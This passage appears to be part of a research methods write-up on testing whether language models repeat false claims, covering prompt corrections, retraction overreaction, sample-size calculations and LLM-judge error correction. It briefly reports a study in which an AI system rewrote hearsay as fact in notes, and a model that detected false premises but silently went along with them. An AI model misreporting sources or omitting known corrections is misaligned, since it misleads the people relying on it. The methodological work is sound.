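Chen and colleagues also looked inside one of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B. It rated the false words about equally unlikely in both kinds of request, which they take as evidence that it detected the error each time and only failed to mention it. If a fine-tuned model behaves the same way, it could learn a correction firmly and still leave it out of a photo caption.

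Several of these models accepted half of the false premises in a work request, even though they had no special training on those premises. The experiment on labeled falsehoods therefore needs an unexposed control that answers the same work requests as the exposed model.

### Corrections given in the prompt

Telling a model in the prompt to correct misinformation, instead of using training data to do so, works unevenly. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes adding misinformation to questions that models could otherwise answer and telling them to correct it. The models corrected only 48% of it and followed it 31% of the time. One of the smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B, did worse with the instruction than without it.

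A note about where a claim comes from can make a model much less likely to accept a lie, but this doesn't work for every model. Metales and colleagues added a note to their three identical reports saying that all three were reprints of one story. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies about invented people, down from 76%. Phi4 still accepted 82%, and the slight drop from 90% could be chance.

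Models can also react too strongly to a correction. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open models to pick a candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. In one example, B had both priority and the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the statement about priority. B was still the right choice, but the models often dropped B. Their accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7% in such cases, compared with 93.1% when the withdrawal changed the answer.

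The models seem to have treated the loss of one reason as a sign that the answer was wrong. The same pattern appeared on two sets of logic problems but not on bAbI, a set of simple stories, where the models did slightly better when the answer stayed the same. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. In a test of five models, reminders to consider the remaining evidence helped by only about 3 points on average across the four tasks. Fine-tuning on examples of the same task helped by 32 to 53 points on average, but little of this gain carried over to other tasks.

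As with the vaccine, testing only false claims would miss this overreaction, so the experimenters should also retract reasons for true claims. If someone cites an old map as evidence that Lake Baikal is in Russia and then admits the map is unreliable, the model should still say the lake is in Russia.

### How many claims

Suppose the control asserts the false claims 5% of the time, and the experimenters want to detect a rise to 10%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real. The sample-size formula given by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, then reduces, for one yes-or-no answer per claim and separate claims in each condition, to

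n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The first two numbers come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10, the bracket is 0.1375 and n is about 430 claims per condition, or about 1,720 for all four. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 per condition, so a smaller test could easily miss a small but real effect.

Rotating the claims through the conditions means the experiment needs far fewer of them. Some claims are harder than others for every model, and comparing exposed and unexposed answers to the same claim cancels out this shared variation. If those answers have a correlation of 0.3, about 310 claims are enough in total.

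Asking ten questions about each of 43 claims would reach 430 answers, but they wouldn't be independent. A model that has learned that Lake Baikal is in Mongolia, for example, will probably get several of the ten questions about it wrong together. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same claim, the 430 answers provide only as much evidence as 430 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 78, independent ones. If answers about the same claim always agreed, that number would fall to 43.

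Miller found the same problem in a real mathematics test that asked each question in several languages. The correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one, and a test with that much overlap needs about 3.5 times as many answers to be as precise as it appears. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. To estimate uncertainty, it resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. The equivalent for labeled falsehoods is to resample whole claims.

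Several questions per claim are still worth asking, to find out which wordings lead the model to repeat the falsehood. The experimenters should also draw several answers to each question, with the settings users would have. Miller warns against reducing the randomness of a model's answers to get steadier scores. Here that could hide the effect entirely, because a model that always picks the most likely word would never show a false answer that ranks second.

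### Errors by an automatic judge

Thousands of answers are too many to read by hand, so the experimenters would probably have another language model judge them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation between the true rate and the rate that the judge reports:

reported rate = true rate · sensitivity + (1 − true rate) · (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of real assertions that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly passes. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, true rates of 5% and 10% are measured as 9.25% and 13.5%, so the difference shrinks from 5 points to 4.25. Detecting it takes about 870 claims per condition instead of 430.

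A judge that makes more mistakes about one model than the other is worse, because it can create an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose both models really assert the myth in 5% of their answers. The control mentions the myth only to reject it in another 10%, and the exposed model, which was trained on corrections, does so in another 60%. If the judge mistakes a tenth of these rejections for assertions and makes no other errors, it will report 6% for the control and 11% for the exposed model, a five-point difference caused entirely by its mistakes.

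An error rate of 10% is plausible. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, GPT-4 classified 10% of rebuttals as misinformation. When asked directly whether the rebuttals used the false claim or only mentioned it, it got 23% wrong. Newer models may do better, but the experimenters would have to check.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of the answers, using those labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and correcting the reported rate with these estimates. The sample must include answers from each model. In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions, the judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and a correction that assumed equal accuracy ranked the wrong model first with high confidence.

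Before grading starts, the experimenters need a rule for answers that both affirm a false claim and object to it. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, 29.4% of the replies to users who were looking for information did both, and an experiment with 300 people suggested that such replies may leave a misconception in place. A judge could sort answers into those that assert the claim, reject it, do both, or do neither. The experimenters could then report the mixed answers separately instead of letting the judge decide case by case how to count them.

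The judge also needs a narrow question. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes judges that flagged answers that had avoided a planted false claim. People checked 25 of these answers and found a different, real error in 22. An answer that puts Lake Baikal in Russia but gets its depth wrong should not count as repeating the myth about its location. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the judge exactly what was false in each premise. On 200 answers, the judge agreed with people about 93.5% of the time on whether the model had corrected the error.

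Even when asked a narrow question, a judge can miss a change in how firmly an answer states a claim. In *FACTWASH* (2026), a judge had to spot notes in which an AI system had rewritten hearsay as fact. It missed 14 of the 20 that a human reader had flagged, often on the grounds that the core fact had survived. Such a judge might treat "Some people place Lake Baikal in Mongolia" and "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia" as equivalent. The human-labeled sample should therefore include many answers that mention the myth, whether or not the judge flagged them.
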